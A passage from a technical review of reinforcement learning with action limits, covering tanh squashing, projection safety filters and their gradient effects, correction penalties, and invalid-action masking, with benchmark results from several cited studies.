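Replacing clipping with tanh left most actions near a bound as long as the entropy bonus stayed the same. Measuring entropy after tanh is applied pulls the mean towards the centre, because the gradient of that entropy with respect to the mean is −2 times the average of tanh(u), where u is the action before tanh. But the policy with the fewest actions near a bound did not have the highest return. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies limited to the two extreme commands solved a range of control tasks.

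Random noise only partly explained the extreme commands. In the clipped Gaussian, 82 per cent of the means were outside the range, and on the same states, 84 per cent of actions would still have been near a bound without the noise.

Removing the noise can also ruin a policy that has learned to depend on it. When He and colleagues executed the mean action instead of sampling, the return of the tanh policy fell from 13,829 to 899 with the usual bonus and from 16,011 to 9,154 without a bonus. An engineer who plans to deploy a policy without sampling should therefore test it that way.

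On a second task, making a simulated dog stand, measuring entropy after squashing gave the highest return, 594, compared with 470 for the usual entropy bonus and 464 for no bonus. Directly penalising mean actions far from the centre reduced actions at the bounds even further, to 0.2 per cent, but the return was only 484. So keeping the mean away from the bounds was not enough to produce the higher return, although He and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive because they trained only three policies per method.

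## Safety filters that correct actions

Fixed bounds limit each command separately. Many real limits tie several commands together or change with the situation. Two heaters may share one fuse, and a robot's safe speed depends on how close the nearest person is. A safety filter enforces such limits by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. For a proposed action u in state s, it executes

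$$\Phi(s,u)=\arg\min_{a\in A(s)}\tfrac12\lVert a-u\rVert^2,$$

where A(s) is the set of allowed actions. In other words, the filter projects the proposal onto the allowed set. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the set is convex, which guarantees that there is only one nearest action.

### Different proposals, one executed action

Suppose the two heaters blow the fuse if u₁ + u₂ exceeds 1. The filter changes both (1, 1) and (2, 2) to (0.5, 0.5), as it does any other proposal with equal commands that are too large. The room warms by the same amount each time, so the rewards and next states are identical. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It is worse at a corner, where two limits meet. If the first heater also has its own limit of 0.5, the filter changes (1.5, 1) and (3, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) too.

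The Jacobian of the projection describes how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal. Beyond the fuse limit it is

$$\nabla_u\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first command by 0.1 moves 0.05 of power from the second heater to the first. Raising both commands by 0.1 has no effect. The matrix that describes these changes also multiplies any gradient that training passes back through the filter. A gradient of (1, 1), which would increase the heat from both, becomes (0, 0), and a gradient of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5). The matrix has rank one instead of two, so the part of the gradient perpendicular to the limit always disappears. At a corner, where two limits meet, the whole gradient disappears.

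Losing this part of the gradient is harmless if the best allowed action lies on the limit, because the missing part only pointed towards actions that the filter would forbid. It matters if the best action lies inside the limit. Suppose the value of an executed action is −(a₁ − 0.3)² − (a₂ − 0.1)², which has its maximum of 0 at (0.3, 0.1). A policy that starts by proposing (1, 1) executes (0.5, 0.5), for a value of −0.20. The gradient there is (−0.4, −0.8), so both heaters should be turned down. Multiplying by the Jacobian changes it to (0.2, −0.2), which turns the first heater up. Training ends with the proposal (1.1, 0.9) and the executed action (0.6, 0.4), for a value of −0.18. The gradient after multiplication is then zero, so the policy never reaches (0.3, 0.1), which would need no correction.

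### In the environment or in the policy

If the safety filter is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposed actions, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. The filter can instead be the last layer of the policy, in which case the critic learns the value of executed actions and training differentiates through the filter.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both designs. In each, the agent proposes an action based on the state, the filter turns the proposal into an executed action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The designs differ only in whether the filter counts as part of the policy or part of the environment. Therefore, for every policy in one design, some policy in the other executes the same actions with the same probabilities.

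For some algorithms, training is identical as well. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses a random policy and a critic that estimates only the value v of a state. It builds each advantage from the errors

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\,v(s_{t+1})-v(s_t),$$

which contain no action at all. In both designs, it multiplies the advantage by the score of the proposed action. Two learners that start with the same parameters and data therefore make the same updates for ever. In the experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, the unmodified A2C results for the two designs agree to the last digit in all four tasks.

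The designs differ for deterministic policies, which output a single action π(s) and improve it by following the slope of the critic's estimate q:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi(s)\,\nabla_u q(s,u)\big].$$

With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic gives (1, 1) and (2, 2) the same value, so it is flat between them. With the filter in the policy, the critic may have a slope there, but the filter's Jacobian cancels it. By the chain rule, the two updates are equal when both critics are perfect, but they differ in practice because real critics are imperfect. With the filter in the environment, a critic that has seen few proposals near (2, 2) may have an accidental slope there, and Markgraf and colleagues suggest that such errors can help the policy move. With the filter in the policy, the Jacobian is computed exactly, so it removes the same direction from every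 update.

Clipping actions to a fixed bound is the simplest way to make the critic flat. Suppose a motor's limit is 1, the policy proposes 1.5, and each unit of executed speed lowers the value by 1. The policy should slow down, but every proposal above 1 is executed as 1, so the critic is flat there and a deterministic policy receives a gradient of zero. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2018) derives the stochastic and deterministic policy gradients from one general theorem and treats them as different ways to compute an integral over actions. The deterministic gradient uses a single action. A Gaussian policy with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 covers a range of actions, and 16 per cent of its proposals fall below the bound, where the critic has a slope of −1. The average gradient with respect to the mean is therefore −0.16, which is weak but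 still lowers the proposed speed.

### Which action the critic should learn from

A program that stores experience records either the proposed or the executed action, and the policy update has to match that choice. If the program records the proposed action, the update must evaluate the critic at that action. If it records the executed action, the update must evaluate the critic at that action and include the Jacobian, and the program must also project the next action when it computes the critic's target.

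Leaving out the Jacobian biases the gradient. For deterministic policies, Gros and colleagues derive a correction that puts a matrix M between the policy's gradient and the critic's slope. For linear limits such as the fuse, M is the Jacobian above, and for curved ones it also depends on the curvature. Without M, a slope of (1, 0) changes the proposal by (1, 0) instead of (0.5, −0.5).

In a single state, this error can help. In the example with the modest setting, the uncorrected update (−0.4, −0.8) would move the proposal back inside the limit. The error can do harm when several states share a parameter. Suppose one parameter raises the command in two equally common states. In the first, the filter holds the command at its bound, where the critic's slope is +3. In the second, the filter does not act and the slope is −1. Only the command in the second state can change, so the true gradient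 is −0.5. The uncorrected average is +1, so training raises the parameter and makes the policy worse.

A cruder mismatch comes from training the critic on executed actions but evaluating it at proposed ones. The critic has no data at the proposed actions, so its slope there depends on how the network extrapolates. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that earlier work used this approach as its baseline. They compared it with recording the proposed action throughout, using twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), a common algorithm for deterministic policies. Each figure is an average over ten runs. In the Reacher task, a two-joint arm moves to a target.

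| Task and limit | Mismatched | Mismatched, with penalty | Proposed throughout | Proposed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, squared torque | −4.7 | 9.9 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
| HalfCheetah, power | 6,062 | 6,759 | 8,255 | 8,475 |
| Walker2d, power | 1,479 | 4,694 | 4,460 | 4,898 |
| Walker2d, power and torque | 856 | 931 | 3,959 | 4,102 |

The penalty grows with how far a proposed action exceeds the limit. In some tasks it makes the mismatched version work, presumably because it keeps proposals close to the actions on which the critic has data. The mismatch made little difference in Reacher with limits on power instead of torque, so an engineer who tests a new implementation only on a task like that could miss the mistake.

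### Penalising the correction

The usual remedy for a flat critic is to subtract a penalty for the size of the correction from the reward:

$$h=w\,\lVert u-\Phi(s,u)\rVert^2 .$$

In the heater example, the penalty adds −w(1, 1) to the gradient at (1, 1) and −3w(1, 1) at (2, 2). Both terms point straight back to the limit, which is the direction that aliasing removed from the gradient.

For the penalty to work, the critic must learn from proposed actions. The proposals (1, 1) and (2, 2) incur penalties of 0.5w and 4.5w, but the filter changes both to (0.5, 0.5). A critic that receives only the executed action would attribute the average penalty to (0.5, 0.5), even though that setting is legal.

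Like other penalties, this one can move the optimum. A deterministic policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the action the filter would have executed, but a random policy with its mean near the limit will still propose some forbidden actions. Suppose the reward equals the executed command, the limit is 1, and the policy is a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5. Without a penalty, the best policy puts its mean far above 1 and earns almost 1. With a penalty weight of w = 0.1, the best mean is about 1.58 and the average reward is 0.97. With w = 2, the best mean is 0.89 and the average reward falls to 0.74, so the policy loses about a quarter of its reward to avoid corrections that did no harm. If the policy can also shrink its standard deviation, it can recover most of that reward, but it explores less.

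A programmer can instead add the penalty to the policy's loss, which Markgraf and colleagues call a per-sample loss. This leaves the reward unchanged, so the critic learns the true value of actions. However, the squared distance has zero slope at the edge of the allowed set, so the loss moves a proposed action to the edge and no further. The loss also accounts only for the present correction, not for later ones that the action makes necessary.

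In *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) used a simulated bedroom to compare putting the penalty in the policy's loss with putting it in the reward. Their filter encodes rules of thumb, such as not heating a room that is already at 26 °C, and its bounds tighten as the temperature leaves the comfort band. With the penalty in the loss, the fastest agent matched simple on-off controllers after 29 days of simulated data, while an ordinary agent needed roughly 200. Agents with the penalty in the reward took two to three times as long as their counterparts, and one of the four never learned the task. Over the first 500 days of training, however, the best reward-penalty agent scored −2.37, slightly better than the −2.46 of the best agents with the penalty in the loss.

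These agents stored executed actions. If the agents with the penalty in the reward did too, their critics could not link the penalty to the proposed actions that caused it, which would have slowed learning for a reason unrelated to where the penalty was placed. The penalty weights also differed, at 100 in the loss and 10 in the reward, because larger reward penalties made training unstable. There appears to have been only one run per setting, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

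Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate penalty critic for designs with the filter in the policy. One critic learns the task value of executed actions. Another learns the total future penalty of proposed actions, from the target

$$y_t=w\,\lVert u_t-\Phi(s_t,u_t)\rVert^2+\gamma\,q^{\text{pen}}(s_{t+1},u_{t+1}).$$

The policy follows the task critic's gradient, passed through the filter's Jacobian, minus the penalty critic's gradient, which does not pass through the filter. The penalty term can push a proposal past the edge of the allowed set and into its interior, because an allowed action may still lead to a state where the next proposals need correcting. It can also move the optimum, for the same reason that a penalty in the reward can.

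### Other ways into the allowed set

Some methods change the update or the mapping and need no penalty weight. One is the Frank-Wolfe update, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2021. As Kasaura and colleagues describe it, the update takes the critic's gradient at the executed action and finds the allowed action furthest in that direction. It takes a small step towards that action to get a reference action inside the allowed set, then trains the policy to output the reference action. The update doesn't use the Jacobian, so a policy that proposes (1, 1) gets a target it can move towards.

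In the benchmark, this method was among the best TD3 variants on Reacher. On HalfCheetah with a power limit, it scored 6,213, while recording proposed actions and adding a penalty scored 8,475. It also must solve an optimisation problem for each sample in a training batch, which made it slow with large batches.

A filter can also move a forbidden proposal towards a central point of the allowed set instead of to the nearest allowed action. Alpha-projection does this along a straight line and stops where the line enters the set, so forbidden proposals become the same action only if they lie on the same line from the centre. With the origin as the centre, (1, 1) and (2, 2) still both become (0.5, 0.5). Radial squashing, which Kasaura and colleagues introduced, applies tanh along the line instead of stopping at the edge, so the two proposals become about (0.482, 0.482) and (0.4997, 0.4997). They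 are no longer aliased, but the slope of the mapping at (2, 2) is tiny, and even allowed proposals shrink towards the centre.

Both mappings performed about as well with TD3 as differentiating through the nearest-point filter, and ran much faster. Radial squashing was less reliable with SAC. It scored −2.3 on Reacher with a torque limit that depended on the arm's angle, compared with 18.2 for recording the proposed actions.

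Continuous action masking, which Stolz and colleagues published in 2024, makes correction unnecessary. The policy samples only from the allowed set, so the proposed and executed actions are the same. Markgraf and colleagues point out that such methods require advance knowledge of the allowed set's shape, often in enough detail to compute its centre or boundary points quickly. A projection requires only the constraints.

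### Four tasks with both designs

Markgraf and colleagues tested the remedies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) in place, steering a point around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, the safest states also give the highest reward. In the steering task, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best route requires actions close to forbidden ones.

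They trained TD3 and A2C seven times for each setting and evaluated each policy on ten episodes. They reported results for penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 rather than tuning the weight. The table gives the average returns for TD3, using the best of the four weights for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
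|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the environment worked better than putting it in the policy in every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge, as expected if the Jacobian removes a direction from every update while an imperfect critic leaves some slope. With a remedy, putting the filter in the policy worked as well or better. The penalty critic was better in the three tasks where good actions often lie inside the allowed set, and the per-sample loss was better in the navigation task, where they usually lie on its edge. The results slightly overstate how well all the remedies work, because the best of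 four weights was chosen after seeing the test results.

The gains require a lot of computing time. Training with the filter in the policy took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long, because the program must solve and differentiate a projection for every sample in every training batch. With the filter in the environment, the program solves only one projection per step of experience. The reward penalty added no measurable time.

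Large reward penalties sharply reduced the return on the pendulum task. With TD3, it fell from −11.5 without a penalty to −45.5 at a penalty weight of 2. The penalty probably outweighed the task reward early in training. The pendulum accepts commands from −8 to 8, and if the penalty used the same units, a single correction of 4 at that weight subtracted 32 points, almost three times what the policy trained without a penalty lost in a whole episode. A changed objective is an unlikely explanation, because the policy trained without a penalty triggered the filter in almost no test episodes and so would have scored better even with the penalty included.

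Without a remedy, A2C's return on the pendulum was −177. The best reward penalty raised it to −25, but a penalty with a weight of 2 raised it only to −156. The per-sample loss gave a return between −7 and −8 at every weight. Markgraf and colleagues write that penalties usually outperform this loss for random policies, but the pendulum is a clear exception.

In the navigation task, A2C did best with no penalty. Its return fell from −19.5 to −22.0 at the smallest penalty weight, and then to −41.3, −50.2 and −56.1 as the weight rose. The number of corrections per episode rose from 57 to 100, which appears to be every step. The penalty depends on the size of a correction, so the policy may have learned to make more corrections but smaller ones. The published figures don't include the size of the corrections, so it is unclear whether the policy found the optimum of a bad objective or failed to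 learn.

### Taking the filter away

Engineers may want to remove a filter after training because it is slow or needs sensors that the finished product lacks. Aliasing makes this risky. While the filter is active, proposing (2, 2) earns the same reward as proposing (0.5, 0.5), so the policy may learn to propose (2, 2), which would reach the heaters and blow the fuse if the filter were removed.

Good results with the filter on are weak evidence of what the policy has learned. In Di Natale and colleagues' plots of untrained agents, the filter alone kept the bedroom at an acceptable temperature. The filter still sometimes corrected the agents after training, and the method keeps it on during use.

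Markgraf and colleagues kept the filter on during their tests but counted its corrections. The filter changes only forbidden proposals, so removing it would have changed nothing in an episode with no corrections. The following figures are for the filter in the environment.

| Algorithm and task | Corrections per episode, no penalty | Return | Corrections per episode, with penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
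| TD3, quadrotor (w = 2) | 194 | −49.4 | 46 | −42.8 |
| TD3, energy (w = 2) | 17 | −16.1 | 0 | −20.9 |
| A2C, pendulum (w = 0.5) | 170 | −177.1 | 0.5 | −24.6 |
| A2C, navigation (w = 1) | 57 | −19.5 | 100 | −50.2 |

On the quadrotor, the penalty improved the return and removed three quarters of the corrections, but the policy still needed 46 per episode, so it is not ready to fly without the filter. On the energy task, the penalised policies needed no corrections in 70 test episodes, but their return was lower. If the episodes were independent, 70 without a correction would still be compatible with a true rate of one episode in 25 needing one. On the navigation task, the penalty made the policy need the filter more often.

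The number of corrections also doesn't measure how much each one mattered, since a single large correction may have prevented a crash while forty-six tiny ones may have made little difference. An engineer who plans to remove the filter should therefore record the size of each correction and then run the policy in simulation with the filter off. This is especially important with the per-sample loss, which tends to leave proposals at the edge of the allowed set, where a small error can push them outside it.

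Adding a filter to a policy that trained without one can also lead to a poor choice, because the allowed action nearest to the overall best may not be the best allowed action. Gros and colleagues analyse this problem for Q-learning, which learns the value of every action and picks the action with the highest value. Suppose the first heater warms an empty corridor and the second an occupied office, so that the value is −(a₁ − 1)² − 9(a₂ − 1)². The best setting without a fuse is (1, 1). The filter changes it to (0.5, 0.5), which has a value of −2.5, although (0.1, 0.9) is also allowed and has a value of −0.9. In this case, Gros and colleagues recommend skipping the projection and searching the allowed set for the action with the highest learned value.

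## Forbidden discrete actions: penalties and masks

A filter can replace a forbidden motor command with the nearest allowed one, but many policies choose from a list of discrete actions with no measure of distance between them. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of the video game Dota 2, which has 1,837,080 actions, only some of which the rules allow at any moment. Programmers can penalise the policy for picking a forbidden action, or use a mask to set that action's probability to zero before the policy picks.

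### What a mask does to the gradient

To choose from a list, the policy network outputs a number for each action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i\mid s)=\frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}} .$$

Huang and Ontañón's example has four actions, and every logit is 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. If the rules forbid the third action, the program replaces its logit with −100,000,000 before applying the softmax. Suppose the policy then picks the first action and earns a reward of 1. The last two rows show the update to each logit, computed without a baseline.

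| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (forbidden) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Update without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Update with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The masked update does not adjust the forbidden logit, because the program has replaced it with a constant. Huang and Ontañón prove that this update is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either keeps a logit or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the policy-gradient theorem requires. The program must apply the same mask when it collects data and when it computes the update.

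A state in which the rules forbid every action needs separate treatment. If the mask sets all four logits to −100,000,000, they are equal, so the softmax gives each forbidden action a probability of 0.25.

### A harvesting game

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties on μRTS, a small strategy game. A worker earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base, in episodes of up to 200 steps. Each action specified a unit, a type of order and the details of that order. Usually only the base and one worker could take orders, so a randomly chosen map square held a usable unit 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4 × 4 map and 0.35 per cent of the time on a 24 × 24 map. The mask restricted only the choice of which unit acted and which was attacked, so the policy could still give a worker an impossible order.

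They trained PPO for 500,000 steps with four random seeds per setting. The table gives the average return at the end.

| Method | 4 × 4 | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No penalty, no mask | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mask | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Naive mask | 59.6 | 40 | 40 | 38.5 |
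| Mask in training only | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 1 and agents with a penalty of 0.01 found their first reward equally early, after about 0.5 per cent of training. But the agents with the larger penalty ended with a return of 0, while those with the smaller penalty reached 40. The size of the penalty therefore mattered even after agents had found a reward. On the larger maps, agents without any penalty also failed, so the penalty cannot be the only cause of failure there. Most random orders were invalid, and rewards were too rare to learn from.

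On the 10 × 10 map, agents without a penalty selected an invalid unit about 193 times per episode. With a penalty of any size, the count was zero, but the return was at most 0.5. The penalised agents had apparently learned to select a unit of their own and then give it an order that achieved nothing, such as the game's "no operation". This is another case of avoiding a penalty by doing nothing. The counts cover only the choice of unit, so they do not show which orders the agents gave.

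The one exception was the 24 × 24 map with a penalty of 1, where agents selected an empty or otherwise invalid square 49.7 times per episode on average. That average would result if one of the four runs did so at nearly every step and the other three never did.

The masked agent is given information about which units it can use, whereas the penalised agent has to learn this, so the experiment does not compare two ways of teaching the same thing. A programmer who already knows the rule gains a lot by supplying it, and the gain grows with the number of invalid actions. With the mask, agents found their first reward after less than 0.1 per cent of training on every map.

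### Sampling with the mask and updating without it

Naive masking is an easy mistake to make. The program samples from the masked probabilities but computes the update from the unmasked ones. For an allowed action, the two are related by

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=\log\pi'(a\mid s)+\log\mu(s),$$

where π′ is the masked policy and μ, the valid mass, is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to allowed actions. In the four-action example, μ is 0.75. The naive update is therefore the correct one plus the advantage times the gradient of log μ.

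This extra term averages zero if the critic's baseline is accurate, because the advantages of the sampled actions then average zero. If the baseline is too low, the term raises the valid mass, and if it is too high, the term lowers it, so errors in the critic become errors in the policy gradient. With a reward of 1 for every allowed action and no baseline, the correct update averages zero, but the naive update lowers the forbidden logit by 0.25 and raises each of the others by 0.083. With a reward of −1, the naive update would do the opposite.

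In the harvesting game, naive masking took 12 per cent of training to reach a return of 40 on the smallest map and 49 per cent on the largest. Correct masking took 9 and 18 per cent, respectively. Naive masking had an advantage on the smallest map, where its agents learned to cross to the far side and harvest additional resources.

Huang and Ontañón also measured a much larger KL divergence between successive policies with naive masking than with any other method, and they warn that such drastic changes could hurt performance on harder tasks. Part of the divergence could be an artefact. If a program stores masked probabilities with the data and compares them with unmasked ones during the update, the two differ by a factor of μ even before the policy changes. For an untrained policy choosing a unit on the largest map, μ is 2/576.

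*Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing* (Doherty, Beghelli and Toni, 2026) deliberately uses the unmasked update. The policy assigns each connection request in an optical network a route and a band of frequencies, and a request that does not fit is blocked. When the optical network is busy, typically only 1 to 5 per cent of the actions are valid. Doherty, Beghelli and Toni argue that letting the update reach the forbidden logits helps the neural network learn useful features. Hou and colleagues had compared this approach with standard masking in 2023.

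Left alone, the valid mass can shrink towards zero, and training then becomes unstable. Doherty and colleagues use three safeguards:

- An extra loss of −log μ penalises the policy for putting little probability on valid actions.
- The program scales down the update for any step where μ is below a threshold, such as 0.05.
- It ignores steps that offer too few valid actions for the choice to matter.

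With all three, the policy carried 3 to 4 per cent more traffic than the best simple routing rule on networks of 143 and 100 nodes, at a blocking rate of 0.1 per cent. Without the scaling, blocking on the 100-node network fell at first and then rose well above the simple rule's. With standard masking, training did not converge on either network.

That failure is the strongest evidence here against standard masking, but it is limited. Doherty and colleagues removed one component at a time from a complete method, apparently without retuning the rest, so standard masking might work on the same networks with a different learning rate. Their plots show the spread across parallel simulations, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

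### Unlearning an action before it is useful

Training without a mask can fail even when invalid actions carry no penalty. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a corridor that leads to a staircase. The agent must walk right to reach the staircase and then choose "descend", which does nothing anywhere else. In the corridor, each attempt to descend wastes a step, so training makes "descend" less likely there. The network uses the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent has ever been there. When the agent finally arrives, it hardly ever tries the action it needs. A mask prevents this by blocking updates to the "descend" logit in the corridor.

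The gradient is correct throughout. The signal is misleading because all the data come from places where the action is useless.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound for policies whose logits are linear in a fixed set of features. Each state s has a feature vector φ(s), each action has a weight vector w, and the logit is their product φ(s)ᵀw. All n actions start out equally likely. Let a be an action that is invalid in every state visited so far and valid in a new state s*. The theorem has two conditions:

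- Dominance gap: in every visited state, a has a lower expected return than the best valid action.
- Feature alignment: φ(s*)ᵀ𝔼[c(s)φ(s)] is positive, where c(s) is the probability of a times the size of its advantage. Roughly, the staircase must resemble the places where the agent unlearned "descend".

With a learning rate η, each update then lowers the logit of a at s* by κ, and after T updates its probability obeys

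$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{1}{n}\exp\Big(-\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}\kappa_\tau\Big),\qquad \kappa_\tau=\eta\,\phi(s^*)^\top\mathbb{E}\big[c_\tau(s)\,\phi(s)\big].$$

For example, if there are four actions and each update lowers the logit by 0.01, the probability after 500 updates is at most 0.0017. The agent would then try to descend about once in 600 visits to the staircase.

The dominance gap is too weak an assumption for the proof. An update lowers an action's logit when the action is worse than the policy's average, and an action can be worse than the best one without being worse than average. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability among two valid actions, worth 1 and −2, and an invalid action that does nothing, worth 0. The average is −1/3, so the update makes the invalid action more likely. The theorem holds if it instead requires the invalid action to have a negative advantage in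 every visited state. That condition could fail early in training in a game where most valid moves are harmful.

The bound is exponential in the sum of the κ values, but each κ shrinks as the agent tries the action less often, so the probability may not fall exponentially during training. If the corridor and the staircase had identical features, the probability would fall roughly as 1/T under plain gradient ascent. Optimisers that rescale small gradients can reduce it faster.

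An entropy bonus guarantees little protection. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a lower limit of exp(−r_max/(β(1 − γ))) on the probability, where r_max is the largest reward and β is the weight of the bonus. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that limit is exp(−10,000).

### Evidence from two games

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the prediction in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. An agent can descend only from a ladder, and only after killing eight monsters on the current floor. Invalid actions do nothing and earn zero reward. Without a mask, the probability of choosing to descend when it was possible fell from 1/43 (0.023) to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps, then recovered as the agent reached ladders more often. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

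In a corridor task from the game MiniHack, the probability of opening a door while standing next to a closed one also fell, from 1/11 to below 0.001. This test isolates the effect less well, because by default MiniHack gives a penalty of 0.01 for an invalid move that takes no game time.

Suppression mostly delayed learning. After a billion steps of Craftax, masked agents scored 4 to 13 per cent more than unmasked ones, depending on the type of network. In the MiniHack corridor, all agents ended close to the maximum return of 1, but with the most complex network, PPO-Hybrid, unmasked agents took 84 per cent of training to reach it, compared with 63 per cent for masked agents.

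The theorem assumes fixed features, but a deep network's features change as it learns. As evidence that the theorem still applies, Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's activations in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was invalid. The correlation was about 0.8 or higher in masked agents, but these agents do not suffer from suppression. In unmasked agents, the correlation for "descend" fell to about 0.3. A positive correlation is consistent with feature alignment but is a different quantity, so it cannot show how tight the bound is.

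The timing in another run is more persuasive. This agent trained without a mask but also learned to predict which actions were valid. Between 125 and 150 million steps, the network began to distinguish ladders from other places, and the correlation for "descend" fell from about 0.75 to 0.3. Over the same period, the probability of descending recovered from below 0.001 to above 0.1.

### Taking the mask away

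A masked policy learns little about which actions are valid, because an action's logit receives no update in the states where the action is forbidden. In Craftax, masked agents gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5, before masking, in places where it was invalid. This is harmless while the mask remains, but the rule that determines the mask may be available only in a simulator.

In the harvesting game, agents kept between 43 and 84 per cent of their return when the mask was removed after training. On the two largest maps, they selected an invalid unit in about 150 to 165 of 200 steps. In Craftax, PPO-Hybrid's return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Craftax subtracts 0.1 for each lost health point, so an agent that lost nine health points and achieved nothing would score −0.9. An invalid order in the harvesting game only wastes time, which may be why those agents did better.

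Zabounidis and colleagues address this by adding a classifier with an output for each action, which predicts whether the action is valid from the same internal features the policy uses. The true mask provides the labels during training. Afterwards, the program can build a mask from the predictions.

| PPO-Hybrid agent in Craftax | Return with true masks | Return without true masks |
|---|---|---|
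| Trained without masks | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Trained with masks | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Trained with masks and classifier | 48.8 | 43.2, using learned masks |

Replacing true masks with learned ones reduced the return of the agent with the classifier by 11 per cent, from 48.8 to 43.2. The paper reports a reduction of only 2 per cent because it compares 43.2 with 43.9, the return of the agent trained without masks. Given a billion training steps, an engineer who cannot supply true masks afterwards would therefore have done about as well by never using masks. Learned masks are more useful when training is short, or when someone needs to inspect and correct the classifier's predictions of which actions are allowed.

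With learned masks, the return depended heavily on the classifier's training loss. A standard loss for rare categories gave a return of only 21.2, while a loss that gives more weight to errors that would change the policy's choices, such as errors about actions it favours, gave 43.2. The classifier also seemed to improve the return when true masks were available, from 45.6 to 48.8, but this gain did not appear with the two simpler networks.

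Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, try to teach the policy itself which actions are valid. Their program decides which job a factory should process next. They use an ordinary mask for machine breakdowns, because these are outside events and memorising them would not improve the policy. For permanent rules, such as the order of operations within a job, they add a loss proportional to the total probability the policy assigns to invalid actions. The program has to compute that total before masking, which sets it to zero.

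This loss could bring suppression back. It lowers the logits of invalid actions in visited states, and shared parameters can carry the change to states where the same actions are valid and the mask has no effect on them. A classifier with separate outputs does not directly change the policy's logits. Lassoued and colleagues compared training with and without a mask on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines, replacing each invalid choice with a random valid one in the unmasked version. The masked agent improved steadily, while the other fluctuated and ended with a lower reward. They did not isolate the effect of their loss.

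### Masks that forbid too much

A mask that lets through some invalid actions can still work well, as the incomplete mask in the harvesting game did. Masking a useful action is a more serious mistake because it changes the objective. The best remaining policy may be worse, and longer training cannot reveal the mistake because the policy never tries the action. If the action is penalized instead, a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

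Such a mismatch can be harmless. In the MiniHack task, the game always accepts a kick, but the mask of Zabounidis and colleagues allows one only next to a locked door. Kicking has no other use in that task. In a task where kicking had another use, the same mask would keep the agent from learning it.

A short list of options has the same effect as a permanent mask. Doherty and colleagues tested their simple routing rules with between 10 and 100 candidate routes for each pair of nodes. The best rule blocked the fewest requests with 70 routes on one network and 90 on the other, and it sent only 28 to 37 per cent of traffic by the shortest route. A list of only ten routes would have excluded useful ones. But a longer list is harder to learn from, so Doherty and colleagues grouped the 320 frequency slots on each link into four bands, let the policy choose a band, and left the exact slot to a fixed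 rule.

Learned masks can exclude good actions by accident. The Craftax classifier was right 99 per cent of the time. If that figure counts each of the 43 actions separately and errors are independent, about 35 per cent of states would contain at least one mistake. Wrongly allowing an action in Craftax wastes a step, but wrongly forbidding "descend" can trap the agent on its current floor. The program allows an action when its predicted chance of being valid exceeds 50 per cent. A lower threshold would make sense where invalid actions are harmless, and a higher one where they could injure someone.

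In a simulator, a programmer can check a hand-written mask by saving a sample of states and executing the forbidden actions from each. If a forbidden action earns a reward or makes progress possible without breaking a real limit, the mask probably has an error.

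## Penalty weights that change during training

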